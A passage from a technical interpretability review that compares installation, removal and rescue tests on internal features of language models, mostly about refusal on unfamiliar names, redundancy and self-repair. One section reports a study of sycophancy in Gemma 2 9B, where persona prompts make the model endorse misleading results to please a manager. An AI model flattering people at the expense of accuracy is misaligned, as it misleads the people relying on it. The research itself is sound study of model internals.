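The natural contrast is 179 questions. Installation adds 160 refusals, for a strength of 0.89 (95% interval 0.84 to 0.95). Removal eliminates 12, for a strength of 0.07 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.12). As a fraction of the contrast, the interaction is (299 − 287 − 280 + 120) / 179 = −0.83.

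For Gemma, the numbers are out of 148:

| Gemma 2 2B | Direction from known name | Direction from unknown name |
|---|---|---|
| **Rest from known name** | 45 (30.4%) | 56 (37.8%) |
| **Rest from unknown name** | 61 (41.2%) | 86 (58.1%) |

The contrast here is 41 questions. Installing the direction adds 11 refusals, a strength of 0.27 (0.12 to 0.42), and removing it eliminates 25, a strength of 0.61 (0.46 to 0.77). The interaction is (86 − 61 − 56 + 45) / 41 = +0.34.

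The Llama result is too large to be a sampling accident. The Gemma result depends on a net difference of 14 questions. Its two intervals don't overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the true interaction could be much smaller than 0.34.

### Do the results show an OR gate and an AND gate?

Llama's table looks like OR because either the direction or everything else is almost enough by itself to reproduce the contrast. The direction reproduces 0.89 of it, and everything else reproduces 0.93 (one minus the direction's removal strength).

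Gemma's results resemble an AND gate, but less clearly. The direction alone reproduces 0.27 of the contrast, and everything else alone reproduces 0.39. The remaining 0.34 appears only when both have their values from the unknown name. A strict AND gate would give 0, 0 and 1, so Gemma's results are better described as partly additive and partly AND.

Chen and colleagues found that OR gates typically connect backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often connect paths with different functions that are all needed. By analogy, Llama might store familiarity in a second place, and Gemma might combine it with some other signal before declining. The four runs can't establish either explanation. Llama's table would look the same if the model normally relied on this direction alone and later layers compensated when it was removed, a possibility Che and Li raise.

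The output scale is another possible source of the disagreement, because these figures are rates. One rough check is to convert each rate p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which reverses the sigmoid:

| | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Known name, unedited | −0.85 | −0.83 |
| Installation | 0.85 | −0.50 |
| Removal | 0.93 | −0.35 |
| Unknown name, unedited | 1.09 | 0.33 |
| Installation strength in log-odds | 0.88 | 0.29 |
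| Removal strength in log-odds | 0.08 | 0.59 |

The strengths barely change. If the two contributions added up on this scale, Llama would decline 93% of the questions about unknown names instead of 75%, and Gemma would decline 49% instead of 58%.

However, this check uses rates across all the questions, which may hide differences between individual questions. Llama might answer some questions regardless of what it registered about the name. On the others, one contribution might already be enough to make it decline, so the second would change nothing. The table would then look like OR even if the two contributions added together inside the network.

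A continuous measure for each question would help settle this. One that could work is the margin used in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which is the highest logit among tokens that begin an answer minus the highest logit among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "I don't know". Across ten models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the sign of this margin matched what the model went on to write 97.6% of the time on average. Calculating the margin in all four runs would show whether the interaction is already there before the model commits to a reply.

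### Downstream rescue

Che and Li also ran a third test, *downstream rescue*, which asks whether an earlier change affects the behaviour by way of the direction. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on the unknown name and record how often it declines.
2. Run it again with an edit at an earlier layer that makes it decline less often. For Llama the edit is at layer 12 and for Gemma at layer 8. In both cases it sets the projection on a familiarity direction at that layer to the average for known names.
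3. Keep that edit in place, and set the projection at layer 15 back to the value it had in step 1.
4. Divide the number of refusals that return by the number that the earlier edit eliminated.

Restoring the layer-15 direction should bring back all the lost refusals (a strength of 1) if the earlier edit works entirely through that direction, and none of them (a strength of 0) if it works entirely through other routes.

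| | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, unedited | 299 of 400 | 86 of 148 |
| Refusals with the earlier edit | 249 | 64 |
| Refusals with the direction restored | 262 | 66 |
| Rescue strength | 13/50 = 0.26 | 2/22 = 0.09 |
| 95% interval | 0.12 to 0.40 | 0.00 to 0.23 |

In Llama, restoring the direction brings back 13 refusals and removing it eliminates 12, so the two effects are almost the same size. Rescue strength is 0.26 and removal strength is only 0.07 because rescue divides by the 50 refusals that the earlier edit eliminated, while removal divides by the natural contrast of 179.

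The rescue result also counts against a simple OR gate in Llama. If the direction were enough to make the model decline regardless of the rest of the network, restoring it should have recovered most of the lost refusals. Installing the direction in questions about known names raised the refusal rate to 70%. Reaching that rate here would have recovered 31 of the 50 lost refusals, a strength of 0.62, well above the interval. The layer-12 edit therefore seems to have an effect that the layer-15 direction can't reverse, perhaps by adding other signs that the name is familiar.

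Gemma's result fits its AND-like table better. The edit at layer 8 lowered the layer-15 projection by 9.17 on average, a substantial change to reverse. But restoring the projection made little difference once the edit had altered the rest of the state.

*Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) uses a broader version of this test. The test leaves an edit at layer 12 in place and restores entire residual-stream activations at a later layer, over a span of tokens. In a Gemma model, the edit's effect on a measure of task selectivity was 13.14 logits. Restoration reduced this by 6.87 logits more than control restorations did, or about half of the effect. Subtracting the controls is useful because almost any disturbance to a later layer might change the output. The broader test measures how much of an effect passes through a stretch of the network, but it can't attribute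 that effect to one direction, which Che and Li's version tries to do.

### One token in one layer

All of these results come from the last token of the name at layer 15. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and Gemma 2 2B has 26, so layer 15 is just under halfway through Llama and nearly 60% of the way through Gemma. The opposite results might therefore reflect how far each model's computation has got by that layer, rather than a lasting difference between the models. Repeating the four runs at every layer would test this. If Gemma's results matched the OR pattern at an earlier layer, the contrast between the models would be much less interesting.

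The decision to decline also involves many parts of a network. Nguyen and colleagues searched for the attention heads and feed-forward blocks that influence the margin they measured, using questions that have no definite answer or whose supporting text is missing. In the median model, 5.2% of these components mattered. Components that promote answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining tended to act in later layers and were often too weak to reverse the decision. Declining because a name is unfamiliar is a different case and may not involve the same components. Still, a single projection at one token is unlikely to capture the whole process.

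The models are also small and, by late 2026, old. Brzezinka could make the newer Gemma-4-12B refuse more or less often by steering it, but steering can't show whether installation and removal disagree in that model. Che and Li's experiments establish that the disagreement can occur in either direction, but two models are too few to show how common each kind is.

### The published latents

Che and Li began with Ferrando and colleagues' known-entity and unknown-entity latents in Gemma 2 2B. On 800 test entities from the original study, the known-entity latent ranked a known and an unknown name in the right order about 87% of the time, and the unknown-entity latent did so about 75% of the time.

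Steering with the unknown-entity latent also worked. Che and Li added 400 times its decoder vector at every token from the end of the name to the end of the prompt. On 400 questions about unknown entities, the refusal rate rose from 33% to 79%, with increases of 42 to 52 percentage points for each of the four entity types.

This pushes the latent far outside its natural range. On unedited questions about unknown entities, its score at the name had a median of 4.8 and a maximum of 31.7, whereas steering raised it to about 118. Che and Li took 400 new questions and set the score directly, at the last token of the name only:

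| Score at the name | Refusals | Change from unedited |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 148 of 400 (37.0%) | |
| 15.5, near the 95th percentile | 154 of 400 (38.5%) | +1.5 points (−1.2 to 4.2) |
| 117.8, the value that steering reaches | 196 of 400 (49.0%) | +12.0 points |

A high but natural value has almost no effect. Even the extreme value adds only 12 points, compared with 46 for the original steering, so most of steering's effect seems to depend on also editing the tokens after the name. In a control experiment, Che and Li set a direction for refusing on instruction to its average value for prompts that ask the model to refuse, and refusals rose by 29 points. This makes it less likely that edits within the natural range are too weak to matter in this model.

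They then ran installation and removal on the same 148 pairs that they had used for Gemma's dense direction (the difference of means, which isn't restricted to one SAE latent):

| | Installation strength | Removal strength |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29) |
| Known-entity latent | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) |
| Dense direction | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.42) | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.77) |

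For the known-entity latent, installation means lowering its score in a question about a known name, because the target behaviour is declining to answer. All four intervals for the latents include zero, but they are wide enough to allow for moderate effects. It is therefore unclear whether either latent has a stronger effect on one test than on the other. Removing either latent does, however, have less effect than removing the dense direction. Familiarity at this token therefore affects the model's behaviour, but a single latent carries only part of the relevant signal.

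There was no rescue test for the latents, so they may contribute in ways that removing them at one token does not reveal. Ferrando and colleagues made a much broader edit, deleting the unknown-entity latent's direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream, and found that refusals fell sharply.

In another experiment, Che and Li measured the effect of the known-entity latent more precisely. They asked 500 questions in two forms, one with an entity's common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", and one with a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. They then copied activations from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt. Copying the entire activation at the site (whole-state patching) raised accuracy by 10.6 points, while copying only the latent's value changed it by −0.2 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 1.6. The full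 activation contains information that helps the model answer, but the latent carries almost none of it. This experiment measured whether the model answered correctly, though, and the latent could matter more for whether it answers at all.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found an even sharper gap between detection and control in the same model. At the last token of the prompt, a difference-of-means direction perfectly separated questions about invented entities from questions about real ones, but adding that direction made the model decline less often. An SAE latent that fired on 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones had no effect on refusals, even when amplified 50-fold.

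### A set of features that passes both tests

Weak results for the latents would mean little if the tests never gave strong ones, so Che and Li also ran the tests on subject–verb agreement. They used latents from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which studied Pythia-70M, a model with only 70 million parameters. For each latent, Marks and colleagues estimated how much swapping its value between singular and plural inputs would change the model's preference between verb forms, and kept the latents with the largest effects. Some of these detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others promote the matching verb form.

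Che and Li edited 147 of these latents together, at the last token of the opening and after each of the model's six layers. The dataset's own test examples mostly repeated nouns from the training examples, so they wrote new ones, giving 232 pairs. The behaviour is the logit of the singular verb minus the logit of the plural verb:

| Pythia-70M | Latents from plural | Latents from singular |
|---|---|---|
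| **Rest from plural** | −3.21 | 3.71 |
| **Rest from singular** | −2.85 | 4.10 |

Installation has a strength of 0.946 and removal has a strength of 0.951, so the interaction is close to zero. The rescue score is 0.877. The rescue test first changes 60 latents at the embedding (the vector for each token before the first layer), which lowers the preference on singular inputs from 4.10 to 2.89. Restoring the 147 latents then raises it to 3.95.

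This confirms that the tests can detect a strong effect, but the result isn't directly comparable to those for the familiarity directions. The pairs differ only in whether the noun is singular or plural, and the measure is a logit difference instead of a pass-or-fail label. The edit also covers every layer, including the last, whose output the model converts almost directly into logits, so little computation remains that could compensate for the edit or combine it with anything else. Under these conditions, the two tests would be expected to agree.

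### Writing in the same values another way

The results for agreement also depend on how the researchers write the new values into the network. Suppose an SAE latent's encoder vector, which measures its score, is (1, 0), its decoder vector is (0.6, 0.8), and a researcher wants to raise the score by 3. There are at least three ways to do it:

| Edit | Change to the activation | Change in the score |
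|---|---|---|
| Add 3 units of the decoder vector | (1.8, 2.4) | 1.8 |
| Add 5 units of the decoder vector | (3, 4) | 3 |
| Change only what the encoder measures | (3, 0) | 3 |

The last two edits produce the same score, but a later layer that reads the second number in the activation would respond very differently to them.

Che and Li's *decoder update* corresponds to the first row. For each of the 147 latents, it adds the decoder vector multiplied by the desired change in that latent's score. The figures above come from this method. The resulting scores are slightly wrong because adding one latent's decoder vector can change what another latent's encoder measures. Their *encoder-constrained update* searches for a change to the activation that brings every score to within 0.001 of its requested value. For single latents, they use the method in the second row.

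| | Decoder update | Encoder-constrained update |
|---|---|---|
| Installation strength | 0.946 | 0.799 |
| Removal strength | 0.951 | 0.981 |
| Interaction | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Rescue strength | 0.877 | 0.560 |

The encoder-constrained update matches the requested scores thousands of times more closely, but it reproduces the behaviour less well. Installation strength drops by 0.147, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.18, while the difference in removal strength is small enough to be due to chance. Che and Li attribute the weaker result to later layers taking the residual stream as input, not the encoder's output, so two edits with identical scores can have different effects.

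The choice of edit can therefore create a disagreement between the tests. They agree almost exactly under the decoder update, but the encoder-constrained update gives an interaction of 0.18 for the same latents and requested values, which would look like a weak AND gate. The trained model is the same in both cases, so at least that much of the interaction comes from the editing method.

After installation, the model preferred the singular verb on 229 of 232 pairs with the decoder update and on 230 with the encoder-constrained update, so a pass-or-fail measure would have shown almost no difference between them. But the average error in the logit difference was 0.60 with the decoder update and 1.48 with the encoder-constrained update.

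Familiarity directions need a different method. Che and Li set the projection directly, because using SAE decoder vectors to reach the requested value would have changed much else. When an edit used decoder vectors, the part perpendicular to the direction was 75% as long as the whole edit in Llama and 73% in Gemma. Setting the projection directly reduced these figures to 0.5% and 1.1%, and the remainder probably comes from rounding.

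## Removal that leaves the information in place

Removing Llama's familiarity direction barely changed how often the model declined questions about unknown names, even though installing the direction had a large effect. The most common explanation for this kind of result is redundancy, where the edit deletes one copy of the information and the model uses another. That copy may lie along a different direction in the same activation, at a different token, or in a different layer.

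### Two copies in one activation

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives an example with a two-number activation, h = (y, y), where y is 0 or 1. A researcher trains a probe to predict y, and it happens to use the first number. Deleting the probe's direction leaves h' = (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new probe trained on the edited activations can predict y just as well from the second number.

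The effect on behaviour depends on how later layers use the two numbers. Suppose y = 0 on the comparison input and y = 1 on the target input. Installing the first number then gives (1, 0), and removing it gives (0, 1):

| What later layers compute | Output after installation | Output after removal | Installation strength | Removal strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first number | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
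| The second number | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The average of the two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 if either number is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 only if both numbers are 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The activation holds y twice in every row, but the direction is sufficient and unnecessary in only one row. A second copy therefore can't explain that pattern by itself, because later layers must also produce the behaviour when only one copy is present.

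### The refit check

Training a new probe after an edit takes little compute and shows whether the edit removed the information. Jiang ran this *refit check* on small four-layer networks of five kinds, including transformers and Mamba, a design that updates a running state instead of using attention. The networks learned three tasks that require tracking something through a sequence. In Parity, they receive a string of 0s and 1s and output at each step whether the number of 1s so far is odd. In Dyck-2, they receive brackets of two types and output how many are currently open. In S₃, they track the order of three objects as the sequence rearranges them.

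For each combination of task and network, Jiang trained a linear probe to read the correct answer from the activations, removed the probe's direction from them, and trained a new probe on the edited activations. In the first layer of a transformer trained on Dyck-2, probe accuracy was 1.000 before and after the removal. In the last layer of a Mamba network trained on Parity, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. Jiang trained the network four times for each of the 15 combinations, and the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the first probe's in 58 of the 60 cases.

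The edits hurt the networks' own performance much more on Dyck-2 than on Parity and S₃. Jiang measures this as a *relative drop*, the loss in accuracy divided by the gap between the unedited accuracy and chance. It was close to a third on Dyck-2 and between 0 and 0.049 on the other two tasks. The information was still there in all three cases, but someone who looked only at these figures might have concluded that the networks need it for Dyck-2 and not for Parity or S₃.

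Jiang argues that neither a large drop nor a small one shows whether a model needed the information. This is convincing for small drops but too strong for large ones. Removing random directions that accounted for a similar amount of variation in the activations caused relative drops of at most 0.004, so in Dyck-2 the networks depended specifically on the probe's direction. A removal test can show that a direction is necessary even if the same information remains elsewhere in a form that later layers don't use.

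### Iterative nullspace projection

If one edit leaves copies behind, researchers can keep deleting directions until a linear probe finds nothing. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a procedure for this called *iterative nullspace projection*:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Delete the direction it uses, or all of its directions if the property has more than two classes.
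3. Train a new classifier on the edited activations.
4. Repeat until no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common class.

The *nullspace* of a classifier with weight matrix W is the set of activations h for which Wh = 0, which give the classifier no basis for a prediction. Each round moves every activation to the nearest point in the current classifier's nullspace. Together, the rounds form a single linear edit that deletes every direction found.

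In the two-number example, the procedure takes two rounds if each classifier uses one number. It takes one round if the first classifier gives both numbers equal weight, because deleting the direction (1, 1)/√2 turns (y, y) into (0, 0). The number of rounds therefore doesn't reliably show how many copies a model holds.

The procedure is not guaranteed to remove nonlinear information. Ravfogel and colleagues tested it on word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-associated from female-associated words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still got 85.0% right. For example, suppose y is 1 when two numbers have the same sign and 0 when their signs differ, and all four combinations of signs are equally common. The average activation is the same for both values of y, so a logistic probe learns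 weights of zero, but a later layer with a nonlinear step could still compute whether the signs match. Jiang notes that attempts to erase nonlinear information have protected against one kind of classifier but not others, so complete erasure is an unsolved problem.

Repeated projection may also be unnecessary when the direction is well chosen. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of the procedure with a single projection based on class means, again using gender in word embeddings. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed the similarities between other words less.

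This matters for Llama because Che and Li's familiarity direction is a difference of means. Shifting the unknown names' activations along that direction until their average projection matches that of the known names makes the two average activations the same in every direction, at least for the names used to fit the direction. So another linear copy at the same token and layer is a less likely explanation for Llama's weak removal result than it would be if the direction came from a probe. If redundancy is the reason, the other copy is more likely to be nonlinear or at another token. Attention in the first 14 layers can copy the information from the name to later tokens, and an edit at layer 15 comes too late to prevent that.

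### Amnesic probing

To find out whether a model uses the erased information, researchers have to make the edit while the model runs. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced this test in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They used iterative nullspace projection to erase grammatical properties from the last layer of BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the text on both sides, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

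They included two controls. One deletes the same number of random directions, because any large deletion can damage a model. The other supplies the correct value of the property as extra input and retrains the output layer. If accuracy recovers, losing that property can account for the damage.

These are the results when BERT could see the word it was predicting, which it got right about 94% of the time without any edit:

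| Property erased | Directions deleted | Accuracy after erasure | Accuracy after deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

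A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but erasing that information did no harm. There is good evidence that BERT uses coarse part-of-speech information, because erasing it did far more damage than random deletion and giving BERT the labels back fully restored its accuracy.

Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations are important for predicting words, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Erasing grammatical relations meant deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, which left only 30. When the researchers hid the word BERT had to predict, this erasure and the deletion of random directions both reduced accuracy to 4.67%. By their own criterion, that comparison provides no evidence that the model uses grammatical relations.

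### Erasing the answer from a running model

Jiang applied the same test to Parity in two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, after training them further on the task. The relative drops, averaged over four training runs, were:

| | Probe's direction deleted | Subspace erased | Random subspace of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M** | 0.036 | 0.71 | 0.024 |
| **Mamba-130M** | 0.0002 | 0.89 | 0.013 |

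Neither model appears to need the information when Jiang deletes one direction, but both appear to depend on it heavily when Jiang erases the subspace. The size of the drop is uncertain, with standard deviations of 0.35 for Pythia and 0.19 for Mamba. Jiang also stopped erasing at 256 of the 768 dimensions, when only 4 of 16 runs across both models and two tasks had reached chance. Because the erasure was incomplete, Jiang treats the drops as lower bounds.

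Redundancy is one reason deleting a single direction did so little. Another is that Mamba's probe direction accounted for no more variation in the activations than a random direction did, so deleting it hardly changed them. Jiang attributes this kind of problem to training the probe on rescaled activations, which can give too much weight to activation values that barely vary.

The large drops are also less surprising than they look, because the erased information is the answer to the task and the edits were made in the last three of Pythia's 12 layers and the last two of Mamba's 24. A linear output layer needs the answer in linearly readable form, so erasing it just before that layer is almost certain to cause errors. The small transformers trained on Dyck-2 provide better evidence that a model uses the information in its internal computation, because the edit came after the first of four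 layers. Deleting 32 of the probe's directions caused a relative drop of 0.83, compared with 0.04 for 32 random directions.

After Jiang erased 23 directions from the last layer of one of the small Mamba networks, a new probe performed almost at chance, but the network still solved Parity as well as before. Only a normalisation step and the output layer come after that point, so the answer presumably survived in a form that normalisation makes readable, such as the length of the activation vector. If so, a model can keep the information it needs even when an erasure meets the procedure's own standard for success.

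Jiang also ran a sufficiency test on Mamba-130M. Copying the entire activation from one input to another at the second-to-last layer recovered 97.5% of the difference in logits on Parity. This test measured the sufficiency of the whole activation, and the probe's direction is only a small part of that activation. The result therefore doesn't show that the direction is sufficient but unnecessary, even though deleting it caused only a tiny drop.

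### Three kinds of sycophancy

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, report a very large gap between sufficiency and necessity, which they interpret as redundancy. They studied sycophancy, or agreeing with people at the expense of accuracy, in Gemma 2 9B. Their 948 scenarios involve social pressure, such as a manager asking for approval of misleading results. Instructions at the start of the prompt give the model either a neutral persona or one of three sycophantic ones: an affiliative one that wants harmony, an ingratiating one that wants approval, or a conflict-avoidant one that fears disagreement.

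For each sycophantic persona, they subtracted the neutral activation from the persona's activation in the same scenario, then used principal component analysis to find the main directions in these differences. To test sufficiency, they added the persona's average difference along those directions to a neutral run and measured how much of the persona's effect on behaviour appeared. To test necessity, they deleted the directions at the last token of a run with the persona and measured the change in next-token probabilities.

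| Persona | Sufficiency (layer 18, 8 directions) | Necessity (layer 22, 32 directions) |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliative | 0.86 | 0.063 |
| Ingratiating | 0.98 | 0.008 |
| Conflict-avoidant | 0.40 | 0.012 |

The sufficiency scores for the affiliative and conflict-avoidant personas have standard deviations of about 2.3 across scenarios, so the averages are a poor guide to a typical case. The ingratiating persona's score varies less, with a standard deviation of 0.34.

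The difference in layers and numbers of directions doesn't explain the gap. With 32 directions at layer 18 in both tests, sufficiency ranges from 0.55 to 0.77 and necessity is below 0.003 for every persona.

The yardsticks are a more serious problem. A sufficiency score of 1 means that the edit reproduces the full difference between the persona and the neutral run. The necessity score uses KL divergence, a measure of how much a probability distribution has changed:

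necessity = (KL from deleting the directions − KL from deleting random directions) / (KL from zeroing the whole layer − KL from deleting random directions)

A score of 1 therefore requires as much disruption as wiping out the layer's entire output, which would affect grammar, topic and everything else the reply depends on. An edit could remove all of a persona's influence on the next token and still score close to zero.

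Other figures from Jain and colleagues suggest this may have happened. Near the end of the network, the KL divergence between persona and neutral predictions was 0.11, 0.10 and 0.05, in the order of the table. Their experiments on groups of attention heads imply that zeroing a whole layer gives a KL of about 1.6, 3.2 and 3.6. If these figures apply here, turning the persona's prediction into the neutral one would score only about 0.07, 0.03 and 0.01. The actual scores for the affiliative and conflict-avoidant personas, 0.063 and 0.012, are close to those limits. This calculation is rough because it combines separate experiments, and KL doesn't show whether an edit moved the prediction towards the neutral one, but it makes the low necessity scores poor evidence that the directions don't matter.

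The choice of token could also weaken removal, because the persona's instructions are still in the prompt and layers after the edit can read them from earlier tokens.

A version of the refit check found little evidence that the same activation holds further linear copies. Jain and colleagues deleted ten directions at layer 18 and trained a probe on what was left. The probe always recognised the neutral persona, as they expected from how they had constructed the directions, but it correctly identified the affiliative, ingratiating and conflict-avoidant personas only 41%, 29% and 31% of the time. Its average on those three was almost exactly the 33% expected from guessing among them. Any redundant information about the active persona is therefore more likely to be at other tokens, or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

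### All 64 subsets of six neurons

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example of redundancy in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, using the same measure for both tests. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of neurons that often influence the same predictions. In one group, six neurons in six different layers promote words beginning with a vowel after "an".

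The researchers switched off all the other feed-forward neurons in those six layers, except for four that are important for many kinds of text. They then tested every combination of the six, from none to all, which makes 2⁶ = 64 subsets. The table shows the average KL divergence from the unedited model's predictions on 100 prompts, so lower numbers mean that the predictions changed less:

| Neurons left on | KL divergence |
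|---|---|
| None of the six | 4.56 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All six | 0.06 |

Adding the layer-14 neuron alone closes 3.88 of the 4.50 gap between having none of the six neurons and having all of them, a strength of 0.86. Removing it from the full group has a strength of at most about 0.002. Removing the neurons one at a time would make each one seem unimportant, even though removing all six has a large effect.

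Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", meaning that the neurons contribute unequally and can partly replace one another. Tests on subsets of the neurons support this description better than a single pair of tests could, because they show which neurons can substitute for the layer-14 neuron and when the group begins to fail. Since the neurons are in different layers, some of the later neurons may also compensate for a missing earlier one by becoming more active.

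Not all of these groups are redundant. In another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Researchers therefore have to test each group for redundancy, but trying every subset of neurons soon becomes impractical. One group that Shilov and colleagues found for multiplication has 42 neurons, and so more than four trillion subsets.

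### Where to remove a direction

The scope of an edit can matter a lot. In Che and Li's experiment on refusing when instructed to, deleting a direction at every layer and token reduced refusals far more than editing it at one site. A useful next step for the familiarity direction in Llama would be to repeat the removal at the name and every token after it. A much larger effect would suggest that later tokens had their own copies of the information.

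Choosing the layer where a probe works best can also be misleading. When Jiang tested Mamba-130M on Dyck-2, the probe was most accurate at the last layer, but deleting its direction there caused a relative drop of only 0.007. Deleting the corresponding direction four layers earlier caused a drop of 0.46. The best layer for reading information is evidently not always the one where later computation depends on it most.

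Broader edits are more likely to remove every copy of the information, but they also do more unrelated damage. Deleting 256 random directions from Pythia-160M caused a relative drop of 0.42 on Dyck-2, nearly half the 0.92 drop from erasing the probe's subspace. A broad removal test therefore needs a control that deletes the same number of random directions at the same layers and tokens.

Downstream rescue can also detect a redundant copy. If an earlier edit removes all the copies, restoring one may bring the behaviour back, even though removing that copy alone would have no effect. Che and Li therefore define a feature's "use strength" as the larger of its removal and rescue strengths. For Llama's familiarity direction, the rescue strength is larger, but it is still far below the installation strength.

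### Is steering a better test?

Some researchers respond to redundancy by adding a feature instead of removing it. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied SAE latents in Gemma 3 4B that distinguish the model's usual assistant character from characters it plays or writes about. They argue that ablation underestimates a latent's role because an SAE may split one feature across several latents, so deleting one leaves the others in place. The model may also get the same information from several tokens. In a preliminary check, ablating a single latent rarely changed the behaviour they associated with it. They therefore added and subtracted each latent's decoder vector at every token, scaled by twice the latent's highest observed activation.

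Both objections to single-latent ablation are sound, but they don't make steering a test of necessity. Che and Li argue that researchers who validate a feature by steering "test control, not sufficiency or use", and their results for Gemma's unknown-entity latent illustrate this. The preliminary check is inconclusive too, because ablation would also have no effect if the model didn't use the latent at all.

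Danilov and colleagues showed in a control experiment that steering can produce false positives. They steered with 50 random directions at each of three layers, at the same sizes they used for the real latents. Between 40% and 72% of these directions passed their test for a consistent effect on the model's writing. Some of the real latents made the model revert to its assistant character, but none of the random directions did, so the specific effects are more convincing than the fact that steering changed something.

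When researchers suspect that an SAE has split a feature, they can remove the related latents together, at all the tokens where they are active, and compare the effect with that of removing a random group of the same size. This addresses redundancy while still testing whether the model depends on the information.

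## Compensation by later parts of the network

Removing a direction can also have a weak effect because later components compensate for the loss. In this compensation, or *self-repair*, a component after the edit changes its output in a way that offsets part of the loss. The measured effect of removal is then the direction's contribution minus the compensation. This differs from redundancy, where a surviving copy of the information keeps doing what it did before the edit.

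Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, quantify this using a component's *direct effect*, which is how much its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. Removing the component changes its direct effect, but may also change what later components add:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Most research on self-repair removes whole heads, layers or neurons, but the effects of editing a single direction pass through the same later components.

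### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The best-known example is GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification, in which three attention heads, the *name movers*, copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that deleting all three changes the logit difference between the right and wrong names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight *backup name movers* compensate. Deleting both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from deleting each group alone.

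A backup may do nothing until the main heads fail. Gong and colleagues prove that measuring components one at a time in the intact model can't always distinguish such a backup from an irrelevant component. Their method deletes each candidate head with and without the name movers in place, and ranks the candidates by how much more damage the deletion does without them. It ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they deleted the name movers and held the top-ranked heads at their original outputs, the logit difference fell sharply, which is good evidence that these heads' response to the deletion was sustaining the behaviour.

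McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar responses in a model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. After an edit to attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the model's top answer. They named this the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest after edits to the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. A removal test there would therefore record only about 30% of a layer's direct effect.

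An earlier hypothesis was that models develop backups because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the full explanation. It is still unclear why models compensate for damage that never happens in ordinary use.

### Rescaling and opposing neurons

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair in ordinary text instead of a single task. They replaced the outputs of individual heads in several models and focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had the greatest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. Replacing a helpful head's output sometimes raised the logit of the correct token.

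One cause doesn't require any head or neuron to respond. Before a transformer computes its logits, a LayerNorm step divides the residual stream by a scale S that is proportional to its size. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger than before. If the scale changes from S to S′, then:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

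Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the head's effect. If the behaviour were instead measured as a logit difference of 2.57, the same rescaling would restore only about 0.05.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as rough because such fractions can take extreme values, and they had to cap them at 0 and 100%.

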